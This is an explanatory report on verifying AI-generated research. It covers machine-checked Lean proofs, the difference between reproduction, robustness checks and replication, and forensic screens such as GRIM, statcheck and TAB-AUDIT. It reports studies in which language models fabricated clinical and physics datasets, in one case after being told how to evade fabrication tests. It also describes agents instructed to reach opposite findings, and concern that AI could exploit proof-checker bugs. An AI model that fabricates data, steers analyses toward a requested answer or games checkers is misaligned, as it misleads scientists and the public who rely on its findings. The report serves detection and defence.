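# Replication as the Certificate for AI-Generated Scientific Findings

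## Certificates, findings and the three ways of checking a study

Replication is the testing of a scientific claim with data that the original study did not use. It usually takes more resources than any other way of checking someone else's study. A checker can also rerun the same analysis or try a different analysis on the same data, both of which take fewer resources because they need only the study's files. Scientists used all three methods long before artificial intelligence, but AI research systems have made checking more urgent. Such a system is a program, usually a language model with tools, that can choose a question, analyse data and write up the answer with little human help. It produces a paper with data and code, and someone who had no part in the work must decide whether to rely on it.

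Mathematicians face the same decision about AI-written proofs, and they can settle it without trusting the author or spending years reading. Empirical science has no method as good, so it helps to look at mathematics first.

### Certificates

A certificate lets someone confirm a claim with little effort and without trusting whoever made it. Computer scientists use the word in roughly this sense, and Quanta Magazine explains it with a sudoku. A hard puzzle may take an hour to solve, but checking every row, column and box of a completed grid takes a minute or two, regardless of the solver's skill or honesty.

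Machine-checked proofs apply the same idea to theorems. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. The software around the kernel can be large and have many bugs, because the kernel should still reject any bad step that the other software misses. The manual of Rocq, a similar system, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion.

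On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI models had produced it, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read that from end to end. By the next day volunteers had certified it all the same, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they checked:

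1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the statement in Mathlib and no lookalike. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

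The proof was quick to check. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took three and a quarter minutes on 64. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose models wrote the proof. That would be an awkward conflict of interest in an ordinary expert opinion, but it hardly matters here because the files are public and anyone with a big enough computer (about 50 gigabytes of memory for the faster checker) can run the check again.

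Checking a formal proof also doesn't depend on the author's honesty. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", together with code written to trick the user, and gives a procedure meant to work even for these. The recipient writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the supposed proof inside a sandbox, which keeps the code away from the rest of the machine, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, the tool replays the exported proof through one or more checkers and compares the theorem with the recipient's statement. The recipient still has to trust the logic, the sandbox and the comparison tool, and to trust that the checkers don't all share a bug and that the statement means what people take it to mean.

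That list is short, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, and people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try this unasked. Breitner still supervised the building of con-leche, a new checker with its own machine-checked proof of consistency. Lean now ships with four additional checkers, including con-leche, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

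Lean certificates have a good record so far. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts three retractions since then, all because of a sign error and all among the papers without Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) observes that several AI results without a Lean certificate have needed retraction, but none with one has. The Xena post adds, however, that "checked in Lean" means much less until someone has done the tests, and that nobody had yet done them systematically for many of the OpenAI papers.

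A certificate of this kind gives only grounds for belief. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem concerning which optimisation tasks are hard even to approximate, with a Lean certificate. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), apparently no human had understood the argument at the time.

### Findings and the files that come with them

A finding, unlike a theorem, is an empirical claim about data, an experiment or the natural world, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure or that rewording a survey changes the answers. The recipient gets an evidence package with it. A full package contains the data, the code, the software environment (the programs that ran and their versions), the logs of what the system did and the protocol for collecting the data. It may also contain a preregistration, a dated and unalterable record of the hypothesis and analysis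 plan that is supposed to be made before anyone knows any of the results.

The package cannot certify the finding, because the same files could have come from a world where the claim is false. It does allow some useful checks, and there are three to keep apart:

| Check | Data | Analysis | What a pass tells the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational reproducibility | The original data | The original analysis | The paper's numbers come from the analysis it describes |
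| Robustness | The original data | Other reasonable analyses | The conclusion does not hang on one analyst's choices |
| Replication | Data that the original study did not use | Usually close to the original | The claim holds up on fresh evidence |

The definitions of reproducibility and replication used here come from the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The definition of robustness comes from *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) by the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that studies research practice. A replication can use existing data instead of a new experiment if the original study did not use those data, as Tyner and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) states explicitly.

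### One small study

Suppose an AI research system reports that a four-week online course improves memory. (The study and its numbers are invented.) The system recruited adults through a survey website and randomly assigned them to the course or to a waiting list. Its paper compares 50 people who took the course with 50 who waited. On a recall test at the end, the course group averaged 54 points and the waiting-list group averaged 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around their average, was 10 points in each group.

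Three statistical ideas are needed to read this result, and they come up in almost every empirical paper.

**Effect size** is how large an effect is, on a scale that allows studies to be compared. A gap of four points means little to someone who does not know the test, but dividing it by the standard deviation gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.4. Another common measure is the correlation, Pearson's *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Here it is about 0.20. Its square, 0.04, is the share of the variation in scores associated with having taken the course, so most of the variation is unrelated to the course.

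**The p-value** is the probability of getting a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the course did nothing and only chance separated the groups. For the memory study it is 0.048. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one narrowly qualifies. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is false. It doesn't measure importance either, since a trivial effect in a huge study can have a tiny p-value. The National Academies single out the frequent misuse of p-values and significance thresholds as a source of bias in what researchers report and publish.

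**Statistical power** is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size, where "detects" usually means a p-value below 0.05. If the course adds 4 points, a study with 50 people in each group will detect that about half the time, and a study with 200 in each group will detect it about 98% of the time.

A colleague reruns the analysis with the original data and code and gets the reported 54, 50 and 0.048, so the study is computationally reproducible. This rules out both a typing error in the results table and the possibility that the AI system made up numbers its analysis never produced. Those are reasonable concerns, but passing this check shows only that the paper reports its analysis accurately. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, which summarizes a large reproducibility project, calls reproducibility "a baseline quality check, not a final verdict".

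Next, a second analyst reads the code and notices a line that drops five people. The system had assigned 55 adults to the course. Five stopped attending but still took the final test, averaging 44. Leaving them out is defensible if the question is what the course does for people who complete it. Keeping them in is at least as defensible, because the people who gave up may well have had the weakest memories, and removing them from just one group makes the course look better than it is. With all 55 included, the course group averages 53.1, the gap shrinks to 3.1 points and the p-value rises to 0.12. So the study reproduces perfectly but is not robust, which the rerun could not have shown because it repeated the same exclusion.

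In another version of the story, nobody drops out. Several analysts try every reasonable approach they can think of, and each finds a gap of about 4 points with a p-value just under 0.05. The finding is now reproducible and robust, but it fails to replicate when a separate team recruits 400 new adults, puts 200 through the course, and finds a gap of half a point with a p-value of 0.62.

A replication can fail even when every analysis of the original data agreed. The 50 people whom chance put in the original course group may have had better memories to begin with, and every reanalysis used those same 50 people. If marking the recall test involved some judgement, and the marker knew who had taken the course, the scores themselves may be biased, and no choice of statistical method removes that bias. It is also possible that nobody made a mistake, and that the new volunteers differed from the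 old ones in some way that affects how well the course works but that neither team thought to record. One of the National Academies' formal findings is that a study that researchers conducted rigorously, analysed correctly and reported openly may still fail to replicate.

The size of the second study matters. If the new team had again used 50 people in each group, it would have had about an even chance of missing a true effect of 4 points, so the recipient would have learned very little from its failure to find one. With 200 in each group, it would almost certainly have detected a true effect that large.

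A study can also fail the rerun but be successfully replicated. A bug in the code may produce a wrong number in the paper, so that the study fails the rerun, even though the course does improve memory and a new trial finds that it does. A failed check makes the original study weaker evidence for its claim but does not show that the claim is false. A successful replication among similar adults would leave open whether the course helps schoolchildren or people with dementia, a question the Academies call generalisability.

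### The words and their rival meanings

The research literature also uses these two words in other senses, sometimes exactly reversed. A 2018 review by Lorena Barba, which the National Academies draw on, found three patterns of use. Some fields don't distinguish between the words; political scientists historically used "replication" for everything. Others use "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for work with new data. This is close to the usage of the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who started a movement for "reproducible research" in the 1990s. A third group reverses these meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, did so in 2016 when it introduced badges for published papers and used "replicability" to mean reusing the original author's files.

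Even specialists have used these terms inconsistently. The Center for Open Science admits that some of its own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data and were therefore replications. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025) looked at 49 papers on large projects in this area and found that only 23 clearly defined "reproducibility", while 27 had applied the same analysis to different data. When a paper or an AI system reports that a result "has been replicated", it is sensible to check whether new data were used, because the word alone doesn't establish that. From here on, this report uses the terms as defined in the table above.

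Much of the evidence on how often published studies pass the three checks comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded from 2019 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA's *SCORE* page describes the programme's purpose as building automated tools to give claims in the social and behavioural sciences a confidence score. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 and put subsets of the claims through reproduction, robustness and replication tests, and the main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

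## Why the files of a study cannot certify its finding

Suppose the memory study's data file has 100 rows, each giving a group (course or waiting list) and a recall score. Anyone who runs the analysis gets a gap of four points. That exact file could have at least four histories:

- **A real effect.** The course improves memory and the scores reflect it.
- **Chance.** The course does nothing, but people with better memories happened to land in the course group.
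- **A faulty instrument.** The course does nothing, but a bug in the testing software gave the course group easier word lists.
- **Invention.** The course does nothing and nobody took a test. The AI system wrote a script that drew 100 plausible scores.

From there the argument is short:

1. Each of these histories can end in the same file, byte for byte.
2. A checker that receives only the file must treat identical files identically. (If it uses random numbers, it must give each verdict with the same probability.)
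3. So it accepts the file in all four cases or rejects it in all four. If it accepts, it will also certify a useless course. If it rejects, it will turn away a genuine finding.
4. No checker of this kind can certify that the course works.

A more capable checker does no better, because the argument doesn't depend on the checker's ability. Adding logs, code and a protocol doesn't help, since an AI system that can invent scores can also invent a log of collecting them. Instruments that cryptographically sign their data make data harder to fabricate, but a miscalibrated instrument will still sign incorrect readings.

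Proofs are an exception to this argument because a proof's validity depends only on its text. Leaving aside bugs in the checker, a Lean file that passes the kernel proves its theorem no matter how it was produced, so nobody can forge a proof that passes. Someone can, however, forge a dataset that passes every test.

The files can still be good evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the data are real and not invented:

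odds after seeing the files = odds before × P(files | real) / P(files | invented)

If invented data usually contain oddities that real data lack, the fraction is far from 1 and an inspector can learn a lot. If a forger can draw numbers from the same distribution as a real experiment, the fraction is 1, and the recipient can rely only on their prior opinion of the source. Chance is easier to assess from the files, because the same gap is harder to attribute to chance in a larger sample, but a larger sample does not protect against a biased test or a script.

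### Invented data

How much a study's files can prove therefore depends on how good forgeries are. In 2023 the ophthalmology researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare asked GPT-4, which could write and run its own analysis code, to fabricate data for a clinical trial comparing two cornea transplants. One replaced the full thickness of the cornea and the other only its front layers. Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023) reports that the model made up data for 300 eyes belonging to 250 patients. The data favored the front-layer operation, as the prompt had asked, with a p-value below 0.001. The journalist Isaac Hanson reported that GPT-4 could produce such datasets in minutes.

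The dataset was a poor forgery. The Science Surf blog examined it in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* and found seven flaws with a quick script. The data had no missing values, which is rare in a real trial. Patients' names didn't match their sex, suspiciously many patients were 17, and surgeons had performed planned operations at weekends.

Any published list of the signs of fabricated data can serve as instructions for avoiding them. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 forensic tests. They then gave a custom version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and had it make 12 more datasets. Only 14 of the 304 tests on the new datasets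 found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

In physics, *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared data from a real short-circuit experiment with data from a script that a language model had written. In the invented data, voltage, current and resistance agreed with Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is the computer's rounding error. In the real data, the typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms, because each measurement adds noise.

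A forger can remove that clue by adding noise. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) gave ChatGPT recordings of the idle noise from a common laboratory amplifier, and it generated new noise with the same frequency spectrum. They also had it add a peak a few pixels wide to real measurements of a nanowire. After some further retouching, an unremarkable result looked like evidence of Majorana modes, states that physicists hope to use in quantum computers.

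Frolov and Kravchenko recommend that researchers share far more of their raw data. A real experiment produces thousands of files, and ChatGPT could not fit gigabytes of data in its context window or keep track of its own earlier changes. These limits are a good reason to ask for all the files, but the protection they give may not last. ChatGPT made the fake data by writing Python code, and a program that simulated the whole experiment could write gigabytes of consistent files without the model having to hold them in its context window.

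People fabricated data long before AI was available. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review, cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 clinical trials and found false data in 44%.

Doubts about a dataset can also surface after people have started to rely on it. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint, a paper that no journal had yet reviewed, about a US company that had given its researchers an AI tool. Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The preprint soon became well known in the literature on AI and science. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom it thanked in a footnote, came to doubt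 the research and alerted the university. In May 2025 MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT cited student privacy and did not disclose what its review had found, so outsiders still don't know what was wrong. Readers could check whether the preprint's tables made sense, but not where the numbers had come from.

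### What statistical screens catch

GRIM and statcheck are two of the best-known quick tests for suspicious numbers. GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives a made-up example in which 28 people answer a question on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7 and the paper reports an average of 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, but the answers must add up to a whole number. The nearest possible totals, 145 and 146, give averages of 5.18 and 5.21 after rounding. No set of answers can average 5.19, so the reported number is the result of a mistake or misconduct.

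Brown and Heathers applied GRIM to articles from leading psychology journals. Of the 71 they could test, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible average. They obtained the data for nine of these and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) points out that in samples of about 100 or more people, almost any average with two decimal places will pass the GRIM test. The test can also raise false alarms, for instance when each person's score is itself an average of several answers.

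The program statcheck finds statistical tests in a paper and recalculates their p-values from the other numbers reported with them. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that had started using it during peer review with two that had not. Inconsistent p-values became less common in all four journals, but their decline was considerably steeper in the two that used statcheck.

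Both tools look for numbers that contradict each other. Someone who makes up a table of averages may well produce contradictions, but an AI system that makes up the individual answers and analyses them with ordinary software will not, because the software calculates every average and p-value correctly from the invented answers.

Evidence from known frauds fits the view that a study's files cannot certify its finding. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers. In both groups, about 98% of the testable averages passed GRIM, which checks whether an average is possible given the group size. Crone often had to estimate the group sizes, so that comparison is shaky. Statcheck, which recalculates p-values, found minor errors in 5.9% of the tests in the fraudulent papers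 and 9.3% of those in the others.

Suspiciously large effects were a better warning sign. The median Cohen's *d* was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the comparison papers. But this method flagged only 19 of the 36 retracted papers on which Crone could use it, and a forger who knows about it can invent a smaller effect.

Machine learning can detect subtler patterns. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) trained a detector on real and AI-invented papers about language technology. One of its main clues is a table with conventional headings but numbers to which a language model assigns low probability. When the fakes came from GPT-4o, the model whose fakes it had trained on, the detector had a 0.987 probability of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine paper. For fakes by the newer GPT-5.2, the probability was 0.883. Guessing would give 0.5, and three doctoral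 students who judged single tables by eye scored 0.66.

Screens take so little effort that they are worth running on every study. Jung, Hussey and Elson report in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, is about to require a set of such checks in all its health reviews. If a study fails, whoever produced it should explain why. Passing is weak evidence, and it will get weaker as more forgers run the same screens on their work before handing it over.

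### Software and biology

Programmers can learn a lot about whether AI-written code works by running it. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that verification works differently for AI-written science. When a program fails a test, a coding agent can discard that version, so repeated attempts rule out faulty versions. Running a biologist's analysis code tests the code, but the claim is about cells or patients, which are not on the computer. Further analysis of the same data mostly adds possible explanations, and eliminating them requires new measurements.

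Fa and Culjak gave two AI agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), and the second reported essentially no relationship (p = 0.855).

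The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent's estimate is 0.0045 points per nanomole, and the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0050 to 0.0060, which includes that estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small association, and then reported no evidence of one. Someone who read only one of the papers would still get the wrong impression, and neither analysis could establish whether vitamin D affects mood.

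*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) notes that AI research systems have had their clearest successes when a model is paired with an automatic checker. It ranks the checks available in different fields, with proof assistants at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom.

A study's files are much more useful for checking a finding when the finding is about software. If an AI system reports that one training method beats another on a particular benchmark, the recipient can train a model with each method and compare their scores. This rerun is a new experiment on the thing the claim is about. A claim that the method is better in general would still need tests on other benchmarks.

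### Other ways to support a finding

Even if a study's files can't certify its finding, repeating the study isn't the only way to certify it, since scientists accept many findings for other reasons.

Triangulation means reaching the same answer by different methods. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of Avogadro's number, which relates the weight of a substance to the number of its molecules. The estimates came from the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and other phenomena, and they roughly agreed. Each method had its own weaknesses, so it would have been a strange coincidence for all of them to be wrong by the same amount. Repeating one of the experiments a dozen times would have been much less convincing.

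A successful prediction can also support a finding. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet seen in 1682 would return around 1758, and it did. Practical use can support a finding too. Thousands of laboratories copy DNA with an enzyme that survives near-boiling temperatures, and they would notice within a day if it didn't. But practical use is good evidence only when failure would be obvious. Doctors bled patients for centuries without noticing that it mostly did harm.

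Some events happen only once. In February 1987 detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded about two dozen neutrinos within seconds of each other, a few hours before astronomers saw light from an exploding star in a neighbouring galaxy. Nobody can repeat that explosion, yet physicists do not doubt that the star emitted neutrinos.

All of these cases bring in new evidence from the world. Perrin's other methods and the comet's return count as replications under the definition used here because their data were new. The neutrino detectors were separate instruments, so each one's data tested what the others had recorded. A second supernova would be needed only for a broader claim, such as that all stars of this type explode in the same way. So "only" is defensible if it means only evidence from outside the package, and wrong if it means only repeating the same procedure.

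Belew's *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* discusses a harder case from the philosopher John Norton. Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride from very little material. Norton thinks this was reasonable because of what mineralogists already knew about crystals, including those of the similar compound barium chloride, without any general principle about replication. He also objects that such a principle gives no clear guidance on how much a successful or failed replication should count.

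Norton is right that background knowledge can let one observation support a broad conclusion. But mineralogists had acquired that knowledge by examining many crystals. The knowledge also helps only if Curie really had radium chloride, and someone who receives files from an AI system can't assume that the system really had what it claims to have studied.

### Philosophers who doubt the standard

Other philosophers accept that new evidence matters but think scientists overrate replication. *Why Replication Is Overrated* (Feest, 2019) is mainly about direct replication, which copies the original study as closely as possible. Feest argues that it can help rule out chance but not systematic error. Suppose psychologists play children a fast Mozart piece in a major key, and the children's scores on an intelligence test go up. Other laboratories could get the same result with the same piece a hundred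 times and still not know whether the cause was Mozart, the tempo or the key, or whether the test measured intelligence.

Switching to another piece by Mozart or another test doesn't settle the matter either. If the result changes, the psychologists can't tell whether the original effect was unreal or they are now studying a different one. For much the same reason, a failed replication doesn't automatically refute a finding. Feest concludes that much good research in psychology is better described as exploring what an effect consists of than as replication.

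This is a serious objection to treating a successful copy as conclusive. In the memory study, a second team that used the same buggy testing software would get the same false result, which it could avoid by writing its own test. Feest's argument has less force when the worry is fabrication, because it assumes that the original experiment happened. With an AI system's files, that is one of the things in doubt, and even a close copy by someone else would address it. Heit and Rotello (2018) take a milder position in *Putting replication in its place*. They consider direct replication valuable, but no more so than other good practices, such as testing the idea in a different way or checking statistical assumptions.

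Sabina Leonelli argued in 2018 that reproducibility means different things in different kinds of research and is a poor universal measure of quality. It suits a standardised clinical trial, where researchers control most of the conditions, much better than an anthropologist's year in a village, where the observer is part of what happens and the village will have changed by the time anyone else arrives. Stephan Guttinger pointed out in 2020 that defenders of this kind of view need some way to tell which fields are exempt. Without one, any researcher whose results failed to replicate could claim that the standard never applied to them.

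Exempting a study from replication also wouldn't make its files more trustworthy. If an AI system supplied interview transcripts from the village, a recipient could still ask to speak to some of the people in them.

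## Collecting the evidence package and rerunning the analysis

The recipient runs the author's code on the author's data to check whether the paper's numbers come from the analysis it describes, though a study's files can't certify its finding. The rerun often takes only minutes once the files are complete, but many packages are incomplete, and far more reruns fail because of missing files than because of wrong numbers.

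### What to ask for

A package from an AI research system should contain everything a human author would supply, plus a record of what the AI did.

| Item | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Errors can enter while someone cleans the data, and they are hard to find without the original file |
| Cleaned data | The analysis can still run if the cleaning code fails |
| Cleaning and analysis code | A paper's methods section rarely gives every step |
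| Software environment | Another version of a program may crash or give different numbers |
| Random seeds | A seed is the starting value for a random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same "random" draws |
| README file | It explains which script makes which table and what each variable means |
| Model version and settings | Another AI model may label or analyse the same data differently |
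| Prompts | They show whether someone asked the system for a particular answer |
| Full log of runs | It shows which analyses the system tried and left out of the paper |

The first six items are standard for human research. The French certification agency cascad, for example, asks authors for the manuscript, the code, a README, and either the data or directions for getting it. The README must list every file, the data sources and licences, and the version of each software package.

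The model version matters most when the AI served as a measuring instrument. Suppose a system used a language model to sort 5,000 survey answers into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". Nobody can repeat that step if the model's provider later withdraws it. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that a US company used AI agents to audit papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found four that depended on models no longer online. The recipient should therefore ask for the model's saved answers as well as its name. Saved answers also help when the model is still available, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

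Prompts can explain results that the code can't. For instance, the two agents in the vitamin D experiment reached opposite conclusions because they were instructed to.

Of the items in the evidence package, the full log is the easiest for AI systems to supply, though human researchers hardly ever supply one. A system can analyse a dataset in forty ways overnight and write up only one, and the paper will look the same as if it had tried only that one. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that the researchers examined 135 AI-generated papers, and that their results point to the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Good records are feasible even for very large projects. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and recorded the source output file for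 each of 1.92 million reported numbers.

Complete packages are still rare. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI auditor on 100 papers from another large machine learning conference. Of these, 87 had released code, but there were only 8 for which the auditor found the code behind every result it traced.

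### A rerun, step by step

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) describe an automated rerun in unusual detail. A language model manages the process and decides what to do when a script crashes, but it does none of the statistics. Ordinary code with a fixed version does all of the calculating, so the model can't make up an estimate. A careful recipient could follow much the same steps by hand:

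1. **Check the files.** Compare the package with its README and look for common faults. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) lists several, including missing files, renamed files, file paths that work only on the author's computer, and values that none of the shared code computes. The program Metacheck looks for such faults automatically, without needing AI.
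2. **Rebuild the environment.** Install the listed software versions in a sandbox, and move all saved results out of reach. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) warns that a script may recreate a table by reading numbers the authors saved earlier, without rerunning the experiment.
3. **Run all the code.** Start from the rawest data available, and record every estimate the code produces.
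4. **Collect the reported numbers.** Copy them from the paper's tables into a separate file.
5. **Match the two sets of numbers.**
6. **Give a verdict**, and find the cause of each mismatch.

Matching is hard because the code may print hundreds of numbers without showing which table they belong to. Xu and Yang match regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one variable is associated with another. If the paper reports a coefficient of 0.28, the workflow rounds the code's output to two decimal places, so 0.2837 matches but 0.2871, which rounds to 0.29, does not. Each number from the code can match only one number in the paper. If two tables both report 0.28 and the code produces it once, one of them stays unmatched.

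This method can still match numbers by accident, since a package that prints hundreds of coefficients may well produce an unrelated 0.02. Checking that a whole table and its sample sizes match makes an accidental match much less likely. Xu and Yang also don't compare standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, so a paper could pass their test with wrong p-values.

They call a paper fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables matches, largely reproducible if more than 80% do, partially reproducible from 50% to 80%, and not reproducible below that. Their worked example is a 2017 paper on vote buying in Colombia, with 25 scripts. The whole process took less than four minutes and matched 31 of the 35 coefficients. The other four depended on a survey file left out of the public package because a third party restricts access to it. The paper was therefore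 rated "largely reproducible", although every coefficient the workflow could test matched.

A verdict is hard to interpret without the cause of the failure, and the causes differ a lot in what they imply about the paper:

- **Missing or restricted data.** The rerun can't test the number, so the recipient learns nothing about whether it is right.
- **Packaging faults.** The code needs a missing software package or uses an outdated command. Someone can usually repair this without touching the analysis. Xu and Yang's workflow fixed such faults in ten papers.
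- **Limits of the checker.** The code may transform its estimates before printing the table, in a way that the workflow can't follow.
- **Disagreement between paper and code.** The code runs on the right data and gives a different number. This is real evidence of a mistake in the paper, the code or both.

The recipient should keep a list of all repairs. Installing a missing package is harmless, but deleting the rows that make a script crash changes the analysis.

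### How often published results reproduce

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of reruns from SCORE, the large US-funded programme. The team took a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals and tried to get the data behind them. They found shared data, or received data on request, for 144 papers (24.0%). For 38 more, they obtained the source data and could try to rebuild the dataset. Analysts assessed 143 of these 182 papers, and 53.6% were precisely reproducible, meaning every statistic they checked came out the same. Including approximate matches, 73.5% were reproducible.

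"Approximately" is a loose standard here. It allows a difference of up to 15% in most statistics and up to 0.05 in a p-value, so a p-value that changed from 0.04 to 0.08 would pass, even though the result would no longer be statistically significant. The team also counted the closest result when several analysts tried to reproduce the same claim.

Of all 600 papers, only 17.5% were at least approximately reproducible. This figure better reflects how often an outsider can confirm a paper's numbers. The 73.5% figure is probably closer to how often authors report their numbers accurately, since many of the papers without data would presumably have passed.

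The accepted manuscript, which has slightly different totals from the published paper, breaks the results down by what the analysts had to work with:

| Materials | Precisely reproducible | At least approximately reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Some of this difference may exist because careful authors are more likely to share their code. But code also removes a lot of guesswork, and Miske and colleagues point out that a rerun sometimes fails only because the analyst used slightly different data or made a mistake.

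Machine learning shows a similar pattern. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce papers whose authors had released different materials. The strongest agent overall reproduced 41% of papers when it had the code, the data and the trained model. It reproduced 27% when it had to retrain the model, and 12% when there was no code.

Xu and Yang's results suggest that political scientists' code usually works when it is available. They sampled 384 papers published from 2010 to 2025 in three leading journals. Of these, 109 had no package, and another 24 could not be rerun because their data were restricted. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 papers, or 94.4%. Among the other 14, they describe only one case in which the code ran but gave different coefficients from the paper.

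Xu and Yang also found that the share of papers that were fully reproducible rose from an estimated 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals adopted new transparency rules. The timing at each journal is consistent with the rules having caused much of the rise, though they could not run an experiment to confirm it.

### How a rerun can repeat a mistake

Suppose a bug in the memory study's cleaning code duplicates every participant's row, so the file contains 200 rows instead of 100. The gap between the groups is still 4 points, but the software counts each row as a separate person, and the p-value falls from 0.048 to 0.005. Anyone who reruns the code will get exactly the same p-value, so rerunning it won't reveal the bug.

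Mistakes like this get into leading journals. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reran the analyses in 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible. This rate is high partly because the sample favoured articles with public data, and most of the articles had already passed a rerun by the journal.

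The teams then looked for mistakes in the code. Brodeur and colleagues report coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies, not counting trivial ones such as broken file paths. Ten studies had errors in their control variables, eight in the sample and five in the main explanatory variable. One of the worst errors was a very large number of duplicated observations, as in the memory example. In other cases the authors had mislabelled who received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one the article described. Many of the errors did not change the article's conclusions. But 26 is probably an undercount, because many packages lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned it, so the teams could not check either for mistakes.

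Rewriting the analysis can catch errors that a rerun would repeat. Some teams rewrote it in another statistical language or without looking at the original code. In 23 such exercises, they found major differences in three studies and minor ones in ten. Some minor differences are expected because statistics programs can round numbers and draw random samples differently.

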